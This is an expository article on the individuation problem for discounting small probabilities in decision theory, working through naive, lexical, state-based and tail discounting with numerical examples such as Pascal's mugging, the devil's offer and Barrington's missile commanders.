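# The individuation problem for ignoring small probabilities

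## Ignoring tiny probabilities, and why it matters what counts as one outcome

The individuation problem is an objection to a proposal in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. The proposal is that such a person may, or must, ignore outcomes whose probability is small enough. But any outcome can be described in more or less detail, and a detailed enough description divides it into parts that are each improbable enough to ignore. The rule's recommendations therefore depend on how someone happens to describe the options.

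The proposal is a departure from the standard theory of rational choice. On the standard theory each option is a prospect: a list of possible outcomes (ways things may turn out if a person takes the option) with a probability for each. A number called utility measures how good an outcome is. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, states the rule in its usual form. Prospect X is at least as good as prospect Y exactly when its expected utility is at least as high, where

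EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o).

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X, u(o) is the utility of o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If utility equals the number of lives saved, a charity that saves one person for certain has an expected utility of 1, and a charity with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected utility of 10. Kosonen's guest essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* extends the series to a charity with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people. Its expected utility is also 10, so it ranks higher than the sure rescue under the rule, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

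Pascal's mugging is the best-known case of this kind. Nick Bostrom published it in 2009, building on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if he gives the promise only one chance in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) of being kept, the expected gain is 100 happy days, which is a good return on ten livres. If Pascal is more sceptical, the stranger can raise the offer, so long as Pascal gives every finite reward a non-zero probability and his utilities have no upper limit.

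Such verdicts reflect a general view that philosophers call fanaticism, on which any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Expected utility theory with unbounded utilities implies fanaticism, because a chance p of utility U is better than a certain utility u whenever U is larger than u/p.

Fanaticism is hard to avoid without accepting something else that seems wrong, even though it sounds absurd. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a devil who visits a person with one year left to live. The devil offers to exchange the sure year for ten happy years with probability 0.999, then those for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a chance below 1 in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and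 dies that night. Avoiding this result requires either turning down a trade that looks excellent or denying that "better than" is transitive.

### From Nicolaus Bernoulli to Monton

The idea of ignoring remote chances is about three centuries old. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a gamble that was later simplified into the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and collects 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The expected payout is ½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money would therefore pay any finite price to play, but Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins. In a 1714 letter, which Beckstead and Thomas quote, he suggested that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero".

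His cousin Daniel Bernoulli argued instead that extra money matters less the more of it one has, so the expected utility of the game is finite. That works for money but less obviously for days of life. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, reports a version of the game by the philosopher Bradley Monton in which the prizes are days of life and the coin is flipped at most 999 times. A person with 1,000 days to live could stake 999 of them for an expected return of 999 days. But with probability 7/8 the game ends within three flips, leaving the player with fewer than ten days.

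Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes from the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging that people should not maximise expected utility. Monton holds that rationality requires them to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities attached to them, a view known as probability discounting, which Monton calls "Nicolausian discounting". Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, starts from the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game that has no unique expected utility. Smith defends the weaker claim that a rational person may ignore outcomes of arbitrarily low probability.

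The discounting threshold is the probability below which a person ignores a possibility, and Kosonen collects three proposals for it. The naturalist Buffon set it at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the probability that a 56-year-old man dies within the next 24 hours, a danger that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, his figure for the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day and a 37-year-old's. Monton treats a run of at least fifty tails from a fair coin as negligible, so Kosonen puts his threshold between 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹, or roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion. This matches the example only loosely, because fifty tails in a row has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion. Monton also thinks the threshold is subjective, so each person sets their own. Kosonen finds this reasonable for personal preferences but less so in ethics, where the question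 is which prospects really are better.

These thresholds differ by a factor of around two hundred billion. A person with Buffon's threshold stops trading with the devil after about 9,200 deals. A person with Monton's stops after about 35,000, and by then has roughly one chance in 2 quadrillion of surviving the night. Both refuse to pay the mugger, given the odds above.

### Naive discounting

"Treat small probabilities as zero" is not yet a rule that anyone could apply. The simplest way to make it one is what Kosonen calls naive discounting. Take a prospect and a threshold t. Strike out every outcome whose probability is below t. Then compute expected utility on the supposition that one of the remaining outcomes occurs:

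discounted EU(X) = [Σ p(o) · u(o)] ÷ [Σ p(o)], with both sums running only over outcomes for which p(o) ≥ t.

The person then prefers whichever prospect has the higher discounted value.

The division rescales the surviving probabilities. Without it, as Smith points out, they would add up to less than one. The missing probability would in effect become a chance of utility zero, so the ranking of options could depend on where zero lies on the scale, which is a matter of convention. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a gamble offers a 0.5% chance of 10,000 more years of life, a 49.5% chance of ten more years, and a 50% chance of none. Ignoring the first outcome without rescaling leaves 0.495 × 10 = 4.95 years, which beats a sure 4.9. But if we count the person's whole lifespan, including the forty years already lived, the sure option is worth 44.9 years and the gamble is worth 0.495 × 50 + 0.5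 × 40 = 44.75. The ranking has flipped, although nothing in the choice has changed. With rescaling, the gamble is worth about 4.97 years on the first count and 44.97 on the second, so it wins both times.

So naive discounting is well defined once someone has supplied a list of outcomes and their probabilities. The trouble is with the list.

### The argument

Stated in premises, the objection runs as follows.

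1. Under naive discounting, whether an outcome counts depends on that outcome's own probability.
2. Any outcome can be redescribed as many finer outcomes, each with a probability below the threshold.
3. No one way of describing outcomes is privileged over the others.

The value of a prospect therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of how to describe its outcomes, and if the description is fine enough, a person ignores every outcome.

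An example adapted from Beckstead and Thomas shows how large the effect can be. The devil offers a 1/2 chance of ten happy years and otherwise nothing. Utility is the number of happy years, and the threshold is 1%. Described this way, the prospect has two outcomes, both far above the threshold, and is worth 5 years. But the ten happy years could be spent in many ways, such as by the sea or in the mountains. If we split that outcome into 100 possible lives, all equally good and equally likely, each has a probability of 0.5%. Naive discounting then removes all 100, leaving only "nothing". Rescaling raises the probability of "nothing" to 1, so the offer is worth 0.

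If we instead keep the ten years as one outcome and divide "nothing" into 100 slightly different ways of dying tonight, we ignore the bad half of the gamble, and the devil's coin flip is worth as much as ten years for certain. If we split both halves, we ignore every outcome, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

| Description of the devil's offer | Expected utility | Naive discounting, threshold 1% |
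|---|---|---|
| Both halves whole | 5 | 5 |
| Ten years split into 100 lives | 5 | 0 |
| "Nothing" split into 100 deaths | 5 | 10 |
| Both halves split | 5 | undefined |

The middle column stays constant because splitting an outcome into equally good parts does not change its contribution to expected utility. An outcome with probability p and utility u contributes p · u. If its parts have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, they contribute p₁ · u + p₂ · u + …, which is the same amount because the smaller probabilities add up to p. In the example, 100 × 0.005 × 10 = 5. If the hundred lives differ a little in value, say from 9.9 to 10.1 years' worth, expected utility changes only slightly. The defect therefore comes from discounting small probabilities, not from weighting by probability as such. A threshold applied to each part separately can discard all hundred parts, even though it would count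 the whole outcome in full.

Beckstead and Thomas object that the verdicts in the first two rows of the table differ. They also say the second verdict is plainly wrong. If outcomes are described as in the second row, a person should be indifferent between a 50% chance of ten more happy years and no chance at all.

Premise 1 only restates the rule. Premise 2 takes little more than arithmetic to establish. If an outcome of probability p is divided into n equally likely parts, each part falls below the threshold t when n is greater than p/t. The parts can be distinguished by ordinary events. For example, if someone in the next room flips a coin six times and the results are included in the description, an outcome with a probability of one half becomes 64 outcomes of about 0.8% each. Fifty flips are enough to get below Monton's threshold, and a shuffled pack of cards, which has about 8 × 10⁶⁷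 possible orders, is enough for any threshold that anyone has seriously proposed.

Standard theory gives only limited support to the reply that card orders are no part of what a decision is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most contemporary authors let a consequence include every fact about a person's situation that matters to that person, so strictly speaking its description covers the entire world. "Ten happy years" is a convenient abbreviation. It does no harm under expected utility, for the reason just given, which may be why decision theorists have worried so little about it.

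That leaves premise 3, which is the one worth disputing. Kosonen treats it as an open question whether there is a privileged way of individuating outcomes that keeps them from all becoming negligible. Such a method must be non-arbitrary and also coarse enough to leave some outcomes with non-negligible probabilities. If a defender of discounting declared complete descriptions of the world to be the privileged ones, the choice would no longer be arbitrary, but every outcome would have to be ignored. One candidate groups outcomes by how good they are. Another repair ignores the best and worst extremes of a prospect instead of individual improbable outcomes. A related puzzle is whether a series of similar risks makes up one choice or many.

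### What Smith and Monton say about outcomes

Smith and Monton, who both defend ignoring small probabilities, state their central claims in their abstracts without specifying when two outcomes or possibilities count as one. Smith refers to "outcomes of arbitrarily low probability" and Monton to "possibilities that have very small probabilities".

Monton's word "possibility" is too broad, though it may look safer because "the mugger is telling the truth" is naturally called a possibility and has only one, tiny, probability. Barrington, for instance, uses the word for any single way the world may be and also for any set of such ways. In that sense, "ten happy years" is a possibility with probability 1/2, and each of the hundred lives is a possibility with probability 0.5%. Someone who discounts improbable possibilities would then have to give each life a probability of zero and their combination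 a probability of 1/2, which no assignment of probabilities allows. In a passage that Kosonen quotes, Monton apologises for not yet having a "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory" to offer.

According to Kosonen, Smith holds that the threshold might not apply to simple prospects, meaning those with only finitely many possible outcomes. The devil's offer is simple whether it has two outcomes or two hundred, so on this version nobody discounts anything and the offer stays at 5. This avoids the problem in the example, but Pascal's mugging, as people usually tell it, is also a simple prospect. Exempting simple prospects therefore keeps Smith's answer to the Pasadena game but rules out discounting in the case that makes most people want to discount.

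### Why moving the threshold does not help

This problem is different from the more familiar complaint that any particular threshold is arbitrary. The research organisation Rethink Priorities lists four standard objections to rounding small probabilities down to zero in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, and two of them concern arbitrariness. For example, a critic might ask why the threshold should be 1% and not 0.9%. A defender can reply by stipulating a threshold, as Monton does in leaving the number to each person, or by letting the threshold be vague. Neither reply affects the devil's offer, because the table above stays the same even if everyone agrees on a threshold of exactly 1%.

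Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Each has an absolute duty not to kill civilians, so no benefit could make up for a risk too large to ignore. They ignore risks below 0.3%, and each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Boris's would then hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with equal probability, one holding 99 people and the other 101. Boris faces a single disaster at 0.4% and must not fire. Doris faces two at 0.2% each, ignores both, and may fire. As Barrington notes, the two commanders face different facts, so this is not one situation under two descriptions. That makes the example harder to dismiss, because even if there were a single correct way to describe each case, a difference of one death either way would turn a forbidden launch into a permitted one. With enough such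 buildings, a commander could ignore a disaster of any probability.

One could lower the threshold as the description gets finer, and Smith already allows it to vary from one situation to another. Halving Doris's threshold to 0.15% would correctly forbid both launches. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile is slightly safer. It goes astray with a probability of 0.29%, just under the original threshold, so Morris may fire. Suppose Morris also enters a lottery that awards him one of 1,000 different prizes, each equally likely, if the test goes well. Every successful outcome now has a probability of about 0.1%, so at the original threshold Morris would have to ignore the successes along with the disaster. Any threshold low enough to count the successes, which means below 0.1%, also counts the disaster at 0.29%, and Morris may no longer fire. Adding a lottery that only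 makes a successful test more rewarding has therefore turned a permitted act into a forbidden one.

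## Grouping outcomes or states by how good they are

A defender of discounting can reject premise 3 by saying which description is the right one. Kosonen considers the most obvious candidate, individuation by preference, on which two outcomes are different if and only if the person choosing prefers one to the other. Everything the person finds equally good then counts as a single outcome. If someone is indifferent between winning a dollar and eating an apple, a gamble with a 0.6% chance of each has a 1.2% chance of one outcome, which is above a 1% threshold.

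Grouping equally good outcomes solves the problem with the devil's offer. The hundred equally good lives merge into one outcome with probability 1/2, so the offer is worth 5 again. Coin flips in the next room no longer matter unless the person cares how they land. Pascal still keeps his ten livres, because an outcome as good as 10¹⁸ happy days remains extremely improbable. This way of describing outcomes is also not arbitrary, because the formula uses only an outcome's utility and its probability.

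John Broome proposed a similar principle in 1991 for a different purpose. Under individuation by justifiers, outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular. But if staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, Maurice may rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Splitting outcomes in this way without restriction would excuse any circular preferences. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses Broome's warning that it can leave the requirements of rationality with no content. Broome's principle therefore permits a split only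 where the difference justifies a preference.

The two principles can disagree in either direction. A superstitious person may prefer some orders of a shuffled pack to others. Individuation by preference then treats the orders as different outcomes, while Broome's principle merges them if the superstition is irrational. Another person may be indifferent between ten years by the sea and ten years in the mountains, although it would be rational to prefer either. Broome's principle treats these as different outcomes even though individuation by preference merges them, and enough such splits would again push the good half of the devil's offer below the threshold. Broome's principle also requires a prior account of which preferences are rational. Standard theory is little help with that because, according to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*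 (2017), it assumes that the description of a problem already captures whatever is relevant to the person, so it can't be used to judge whether the description is legitimate.

Individuation by preference is thus the better way to fix discounting, but it lets very slight preferences greatly change the value of an option. If someone comes to care very slightly about the differences among the hundred lives, so that no two are exactly equal in value, the value of the devil's offer falls back to 0. Beckstead and Thomas object to discounting in general on this ground, saying it "gives great importance to arbitrarily small differences between outcomes".

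### When no two outcomes are equally good

In many ordinary prospects, no two outcomes are equally good, so grouping outcomes by value changes nothing. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a whole number chosen at random between −1 and a large number N. If N is 998, there are 1,000 equally likely results. The average payout is $498.50 and the most a player can lose is a dollar, so the game is clearly worth playing. But each result has a different value and a probability of 0.1%, so a person who groups outcomes by value and uses a threshold of 1% still ignores all of them.

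In the limiting case, Kosonen's dartboard, an ideal dart lands on a board where each point gives a different utility. The probability of hitting any particular point may be zero, so every outcome falls below every threshold. In a similar example from Beckstead and Thomas, a person receives a random length of happy life between zero and one year. Expected utility theory handles such cases by integrating instead of summing, which makes the random length worth half a year. Kosonen notes that one might dismiss such cases as rare in practice. Outcomes with zero probability may be rare, but Pruss's game requires only a payoff that varies in many small steps, as money and length of life do.

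Human extinction is an example with more at stake. As Kosonen points out in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, every second that passes could add a little utility to the world. Extinction at two o'clock would then be slightly less bad than extinction at one o'clock on the same day, and the two would count as different outcomes. Take a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction over the next century, spread evenly. A century has about 876,600 hours, so the risk per hour is

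0.001 ÷ 876,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 1 in 900 million. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore each of these hours, and dividing the century into milliseconds brings the figure to about 1 in 3 quadrillion, which is below even Monton's threshold. If survival counts as one outcome, a person who discounts in this way treats it as certain. If survival also comes in many grades of value, nothing remains to evaluate.

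Even if extinction within the century were certain, the chance for any given hour would be about 1 in 877,000, still below the thresholds of Buffon and Condorcet. Kosonen calls it absurd to group outcomes this way and then discount them, because the total risk ignored could be arbitrarily high.

People may not care whether extinction comes at one o'clock or at two, but this kind of indifference doesn't sort outcomes into groups. A person could be indifferent between each hour and the next and still strongly prefer extinction in a hundred years to extinction tomorrow. A single group for all the hours would contain outcomes that the person ranks far apart, and any division into several groups would separate adjacent hours that the person finds equally good.

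The same difficulty affects a fix proposed in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends a version of discounting. The fix is to merge outcomes of similar value until their combined probability reaches the threshold. To see why the values must be similar, suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a gamble offers a 1 in 1.5 million chance of ten million units of utility, the same chance of one unit, and otherwise nothing. Merging the two prizes gives about a 1.3 in a million chance of five million units on average. That is worth about 6.7 units and beats a sure gain of one unit, although nearly all of its value comes from a chance that the person had resolved to ignore. The essay therefore suggests a tolerance, such as a factor of ten, so that a prize of ten million units may merge with one of nine million but not with a prize of one unit.

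The author concedes that this approach fails for a prospect with two million equally likely outcomes, each a hundred times as good as the one below it, since no two of them are close enough to merge. More ordinary cases also cause trouble. Suppose the threshold is 1%, the tolerance is a factor of ten, and a gamble gives a 0.6% chance of each of three prizes, worth 1, 5 and 20 units. Merging the 1 with the 5 gives a 1.2% chance of 3 units on average, and the 20 drops out. Merging the 5 with the 20 gives a 1.2% chance of 12.5 units on average, and the 1 drops out. All three cannot merge, because 20 is more than ten times 1. The individuation problem therefore remains, because the gamble is worth about four times as much under the second grouping as under the first, and the tolerance gives no reason to prefer either.

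### Moving the threshold to fit the case

Kosonen mentions another response, which is to lower the threshold when every outcome falls below it, until at least one does not. This cannot help with the dart, since no outcome there has a positive probability. It seems to work in Pruss's game, where all 1,000 results count again at a threshold of 0.1% and the game is worth its full $498.50.

But that success depends on the results being exactly equal in probability. Suppose the chance of losing a dollar is 0.11%, and the other 999 results share the rest equally, at just under 0.1% each. The average payout is still about $498. As the threshold comes down from 1%, the first outcome to pass it is the loss of a dollar. If the person stops there, rescaling gives that loss a probability of 1, and the game is valued at −$1. Lowering the threshold further avoids this, but the defender then needs a different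 rule for where to stop, because the original rule was to stop once something survives.

Another approach is to ignore improbable outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the threshold. Pruss objects that this doesn't specify which outcomes to ignore first. In the original game, a threshold of 1% allows a person to ignore ten outcomes. The game is worth $503.50 if they ignore the ten lowest and $493.50 if they ignore the ten highest.

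In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that the difficulty is general. Anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure for distinguishing lotteries like these, where the improbable outcomes should count, from cases like Pascal's mugging, where they should not. According to Cibinel, the procedure will either yield fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility theory or produce circular preferences.

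Grouping by value does not fix the problem for thresholds that fall as the partition (the division of the possibilities into separate parts) becomes finer. Barrington's counterexample, which adds a lottery to Morris's missile test, still works because the prizes differ in value. Doris's case is less clear. Barrington's model gives 99 deaths and 101 deaths the same infinitely negative value, so grouping by that value would merge the two disasters and forbid the launch. But if the commander would rather kill 99 people than 101, grouping by preference would keep them separate.

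A threshold that moves with the options has a further problem, which Barrington illustrates with vaccines. A clinician has an absolute duty not to kill patients but may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose kills with probability 1 in 100 million, and a dose that an additive has turned pink kills with probability 1 in a million. Both risks are below the threshold, so the clinician has no reason to avoid the pink dose. Moving the threshold to 1 in 50 million solves this by forbidding the pink dose and still allowing the ordinary one. But if a blue dose with a risk of 1 in a billion becomes available, the threshold has to drop below 1 in 100 million to favour blue over ordinary in the same way. The ordinary dose is then forbidden too, and ranks below not vaccinating at all. It ranked above not vaccinating before the blue dose was available, so adding a third option has reversed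 the order of the other two, although nothing about either has changed.

### Grouping by value does not protect dominance

Naive discounting conflicts with statewise dominance even if we set all these cases aside and consider only prospects in which some outcomes have probabilities comfortably above the threshold. Statewise dominance is the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. A state is a way the world may be that, together with the option chosen, determines the outcome. The simplest conflict is between a ticket with a negligible chance of winning a million dollars and a ticket that never pays. Someone who ignores that chance is indifferent between the tickets, although the first is never worse than the second and is better if it wins.

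An easy remedy, which Kosonen calls lexical discounting, is to rank prospects by their discounted expected utility and break ties by their ordinary expected utility, which counts the ignored outcomes. The ticket with a chance of a million then ranks higher. Kosonen's next example defeats this remedy too. Let utility equal dollars and set the threshold at 0.03, which is implausibly high but keeps the numbers simple.

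| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is as good as A in every state and $90 better in state 2. Grouped by value, A gives $10 with probability 0.50 and $100 with probability 0.01, while B gives $10 with probability 0.49 and $100 with probability 0.02. Both chances of $100 are below the threshold. Ignoring them and rescaling gives

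A: (0.50 × 10) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 5.05  
B: (0.49 × 10) ÷ 0.98 = 5.

So A ranks higher, and because there is no tie, the tie-breaker isn't used. Raising B's prize in state 2 from $10 to $100 has made B worse. At $10, state 2 belonged to a large group of winning states that counted, but at $100 it belongs to a small group that the person ignores, so the person now counts B as having a lower chance of winning anything. B has the higher ordinary expected utility, 6.9 to A's 6.

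One could strike out every dominated option first and discount only among the rest. Monton proposes adding dominance reasoning to discounting, and this would give the right answer here. Beckstead and Thomas reply that it does not help when one prospect almost dominates another. Suppose B pays $9.99 instead of $10 in state 1. B is then a cent worse than A in that state, so it no longer dominates A, and neither option is struck out. Discounting then ranks A above B, by 5.05 to about 5.00, although B is still $90 better in state 2.

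### Discounting states instead of outcomes

The reversal occurred because state 2 counted in evaluating A but not in evaluating B. State discounting is meant to prevent this by ignoring improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. In the table, this means ignoring states 2 and 3 for both options. A and B then have the same discounted value, and the tie-breaker ranks B above A.

States raise the same individuation problem. The description of a state can include the order of a pack of cards, just as the description of an outcome can, and if states are described finely enough, each one has a negligible probability. Kosonen again suggests grouping by value, so that two states count as one if each option under comparison does equally well in both. This has the same trouble with darts and hours of extinction. It also raises a new question, because whether two states count as one depends on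 which options a person is comparing.

Kosonen distinguishes three answers. A person can compare options two at a time and partition the states afresh for each pair, compare all the available options at once and use a single partition, or compare each option separately with a baseline, such as doing nothing. The differences show up in a choice among three gambles on a random number from 1 to 100, with a threshold of 0.02:

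- A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $10 whatever the number.
- C pays $1,000 on 1, and otherwise $1.

When the person compares only A and B, two states matter: the number is 1 or 2, with probability 0.02, or it is something else. Since 0.02 is not below the threshold, the person counts both states and prefers A, which has an expected payoff of $20 against $10 for B. Between B and C, the number 1 is a separate state with probability 0.01. The person ignores it and prefers B, which pays $10 in the remaining state against $1 for C. Between A and C, the numbers 1 and 2 have to be separate states, because both options pay $1,000 on 1 but only A does on 2. Each has a probability of 0.01, so the person ignores both and prefers C, which pays $1 in the remaining state against nothing for A.

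So A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. This violates acyclicity, the principle that rankings do not run in a circle, so a person offered all three has no best option.

Using one partition for the whole set removes the circle from that choice. With all three gambles available, 1 and 2 are separate states and the person ignores both. On the remaining numbers B pays $10, C pays $1 and A pays nothing, so B is best. But if C is removed, A beats B again, as in the first comparison. This violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option permissible in a larger set remain permissible in any smaller set that contains it. Conversely, adding C to A and B reduces A's discounted value from 20 to 0. That breaks a companion principle, expansion consistency, and resembles the blue vaccine's effect on the clinician's ranking.

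Both methods also violate stochastic dominance. This principle favours a prospect that gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Kosonen's example uses the payoffs from the earlier table but pays them on two different coins, with the threshold back at 0.03:

| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the first coin | $10 (0.50) | $0 (0.49) | $100 (0.01) |
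| B, on the second coin | $10 (0.49) | $0 (0.49) | $100 (0.02) |

Each option has a 0.51 chance of paying at least $10, and B has twice A's chance of paying $100, so B should rank higher. The two coins together make nine states. The five in which a coin lands on its edge are negligible, and in the other four A has a slightly better chance of heads. Ignoring those five gives A an expected payoff of $5.05 and B one of $5, so A ranks higher. The same methods ranked B above A when the payoffs were tied to shared states. Changing which events trigger the prizes can therefore reverse the ranking, even though each option's prizes and probabilities stay the same.

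The baseline method gives each option its own score, so it cannot rank options in a circle. With a baseline of receiving nothing, the gambles A, B and C score 20, 10 and 1, whichever others are available. But if the baseline is the same in every state, comparing an option with it groups the states only by that option's own payoffs, as lexical discounting does. In the four-state table, the method again gives A 5.05 and B 5, violating statewise dominance.

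| Way of partitioning states | Verdict on the three gambles | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Pair by pair | A over B, B over C, C over A | Acyclicity within one choice; stochastic dominance |
| Whole option set | B best of three, but A beats B without C | Contraction and expansion consistency; acyclicity across choices; stochastic dominance |
| Against a baseline | A, then B, then C | Statewise and stochastic dominance |

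### Does expected utility theory do any better?

According to Kosonen, Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that violations of statewise dominance should not count against discounting, because expected utility theory violates the principle too. A ticket that pays a million dollars if a dart hits one particular point on a dartboard, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of zero when that point has probability zero. Expected utility theory therefore ranks it equal to a worthless ticket, although it is better in one state and worse in none.

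The conflict can also arise over an event with positive probability. *Savage's axioms make dominated acts EU maxima* gives an example in the statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many parts. An event with positive probability can then consist of an infinite sequence of pieces that each have probability zero. Suppose one act is better than another on every piece, by an amount that shrinks towards zero along the sequence. The pieces up to any given point contribute nothing to the difference in expected utility, and the rest contribute no more than the improvement at that point. Since that improvement becomes as small as we like at later points, the difference must be zero. Theories that also require probabilities to add up over infinite sequences rule this case out.

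Monton's reply is fair against anyone who treats a single violation of dominance as reason enough to reject a theory, but some violations are more serious than others. In both of these examples, expected utility theory ranks two options as equal when one is better, and it does so only where there are infinitely many possibilities. With finitely many states, all of positive probability, it always ranks a dominating option higher, because improving the outcome in a state of probability p raises expected utility by p times the improvement. Lexical discounting and the baseline method rank the dominated option strictly higher, even with four states and prizes of $10 and $100. The reply also does not address the circular ranking of A, B and C, which expected utility theory avoids because it ranks the gambles by a single number for each (20, 10 and 10.99).

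## Ignoring the best and worst extremes instead

Grouping outcomes or states by value keeps premise 1 of the objection, that whether something counts depends on its own probability. Tail discounting gives up that premise. It makes whether an outcome counts depend on its position in the ranking from worst to best. Beckstead and Thomas formulate it as a more defensible version of discounting before criticising it. With a threshold t, the rule works as follows.

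1. List the prospect's outcomes from worst to best.
2. Remove a slice of probability t from the worst end and another from the best end. If a cut falls partway through an outcome, remove only the part of its probability that lies beyond the cut.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2t so that they add up to one, and compute expected utility.
4. If two prospects tie, compare the parts removed in step 2.

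Beckstead and Thomas break ties by the expected value of the removed ends, while Kosonen uses the ordinary expected utility of the whole prospect. The two methods agree because ordinary expected utility is a weighted average of the expected values of the middle and the ends, and tied prospects have middles with the same expected value.

### Why splitting outcomes no longer matters

Consider again the devil's offer of an even chance of ten happy years, with a threshold of 1%. The rule removes 0.01 from "nothing" and 0.01 from "ten years", which leaves

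(0.49 × 10) ÷ 0.98 = 5 years.

If we split the ten years into 100 equally good lives with a probability of 0.005 each, the top slice contains two of them. That leaves 98, so the offer is worth (98 × 0.005 × 10) ÷ 0.98, which is 5 years again. The result is the same because the rule uses only the chance of doing at least as well, or at least as badly, as each level of value. The chance of getting at least ten years is 1/2, whether it comes from one outcome or from a hundred.

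Slight differences in value have little effect on tail discounting. If the hundred lives range evenly from 9.9 to 10.1 years' worth, tail discounting ignores the best two and values the offer at about 4.999, whereas naive discounting values it at 0. Tail discounting also handles Pruss's game with 1,000 equally likely payouts. It removes the ten lowest and the ten highest, so the average stays at $498.50.

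The rule needs descriptions fine enough for each outcome to have one definite value. Suppose a ticket has a 0.1% chance of paying a million dollars. If someone treats "holding the ticket" as a single outcome and values it at the average payout, it is worth $1,000. If they list winning and losing separately, the million falls within the top 1% that the rule ignores, and the ticket is worth nothing. Once every outcome has a definite value, adding more detail doesn't change the result, so the rule still works with a complete description of the world, which made naive discounting ignore everything.

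Tail discounting also avoids the dominance violation in the $10 and $100 case. With the threshold at 0.03, the top slice it ignores in B is the 0.02 chance of $100 and 0.01 of the chance of $10. In A, it is the 0.01 chance of $100 and 0.02 of the chance of $10. Each option keeps a 0.48 chance of $10, so both are worth 4.8 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 5.1. Ordinary expected utility then breaks the tie in favor of B.

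The rule respects stochastic dominance in general. A dominating prospect has an outcome at least as good at every percentile, so its average over the middle percentiles can't be lower, and if the averages are equal, the tie-breaker favours it. But the tie-breaker doesn't help a prospect that almost dominates. If B pays a cent less in state 1, A still ranks higher, as it did under naive discounting.

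### Replacing extreme values with a cut-off

A related approach keeps the probabilities of extreme outcomes but makes their values less extreme. Kosonen's stochastic discounting does this separately for outcomes above and below a zero point. If the chance of doing at least as well as some positive outcome is below the threshold, that outcome counts only as much as the best positive level the person has a large enough chance of reaching, or as zero if there is no such level. Very bad outcomes are treated the same way in reverse. In the $10 and $100 case, $100 counts as $10, so both options are worth 0.51 × 10 = 5.1, and B again wins the tie.

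Pruss proposes a similar procedure, called trimming, which needs no zero point and splits the threshold equally between the best and worst outcomes. In his game, with a threshold of 1%, the five best results all count as $993 and the five worst as $4. The average is still $498.50.

All these rules have a sharp cutoff at the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas note that, under tail discounting, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The rule also still allows long shots above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize beats any given sure good. The rule counts 0.000001 of that chance, so a prize a million times as good as the sure good is enough.

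### When the rule pays the mugger

Tail discounting ignores the mugger's promise only if the reward is among the very best outcomes Pascal might get. Suppose Pascal gives a 5% chance to an afterlife at least as good as 10¹⁸ happy days. With a threshold of 1%, the ignored top slice falls entirely within that 5%. The mugger's reward lies below the cut, so its probability of 10⁻¹⁶ counts, and the expected gain is again roughly 100 days for ten livres. Someone who takes heaven seriously would therefore rarely discount large gains. Kosonen notes that stochastic discounting has the same problem when applied to a person's total utility.

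Her remedy is to measure the gains and losses in each state relative to a baseline, such as the status quo. The mugger's offer then adds 10¹⁸ days with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶, regardless of Pascal's prospects of heaven, so Pascal can ignore it.

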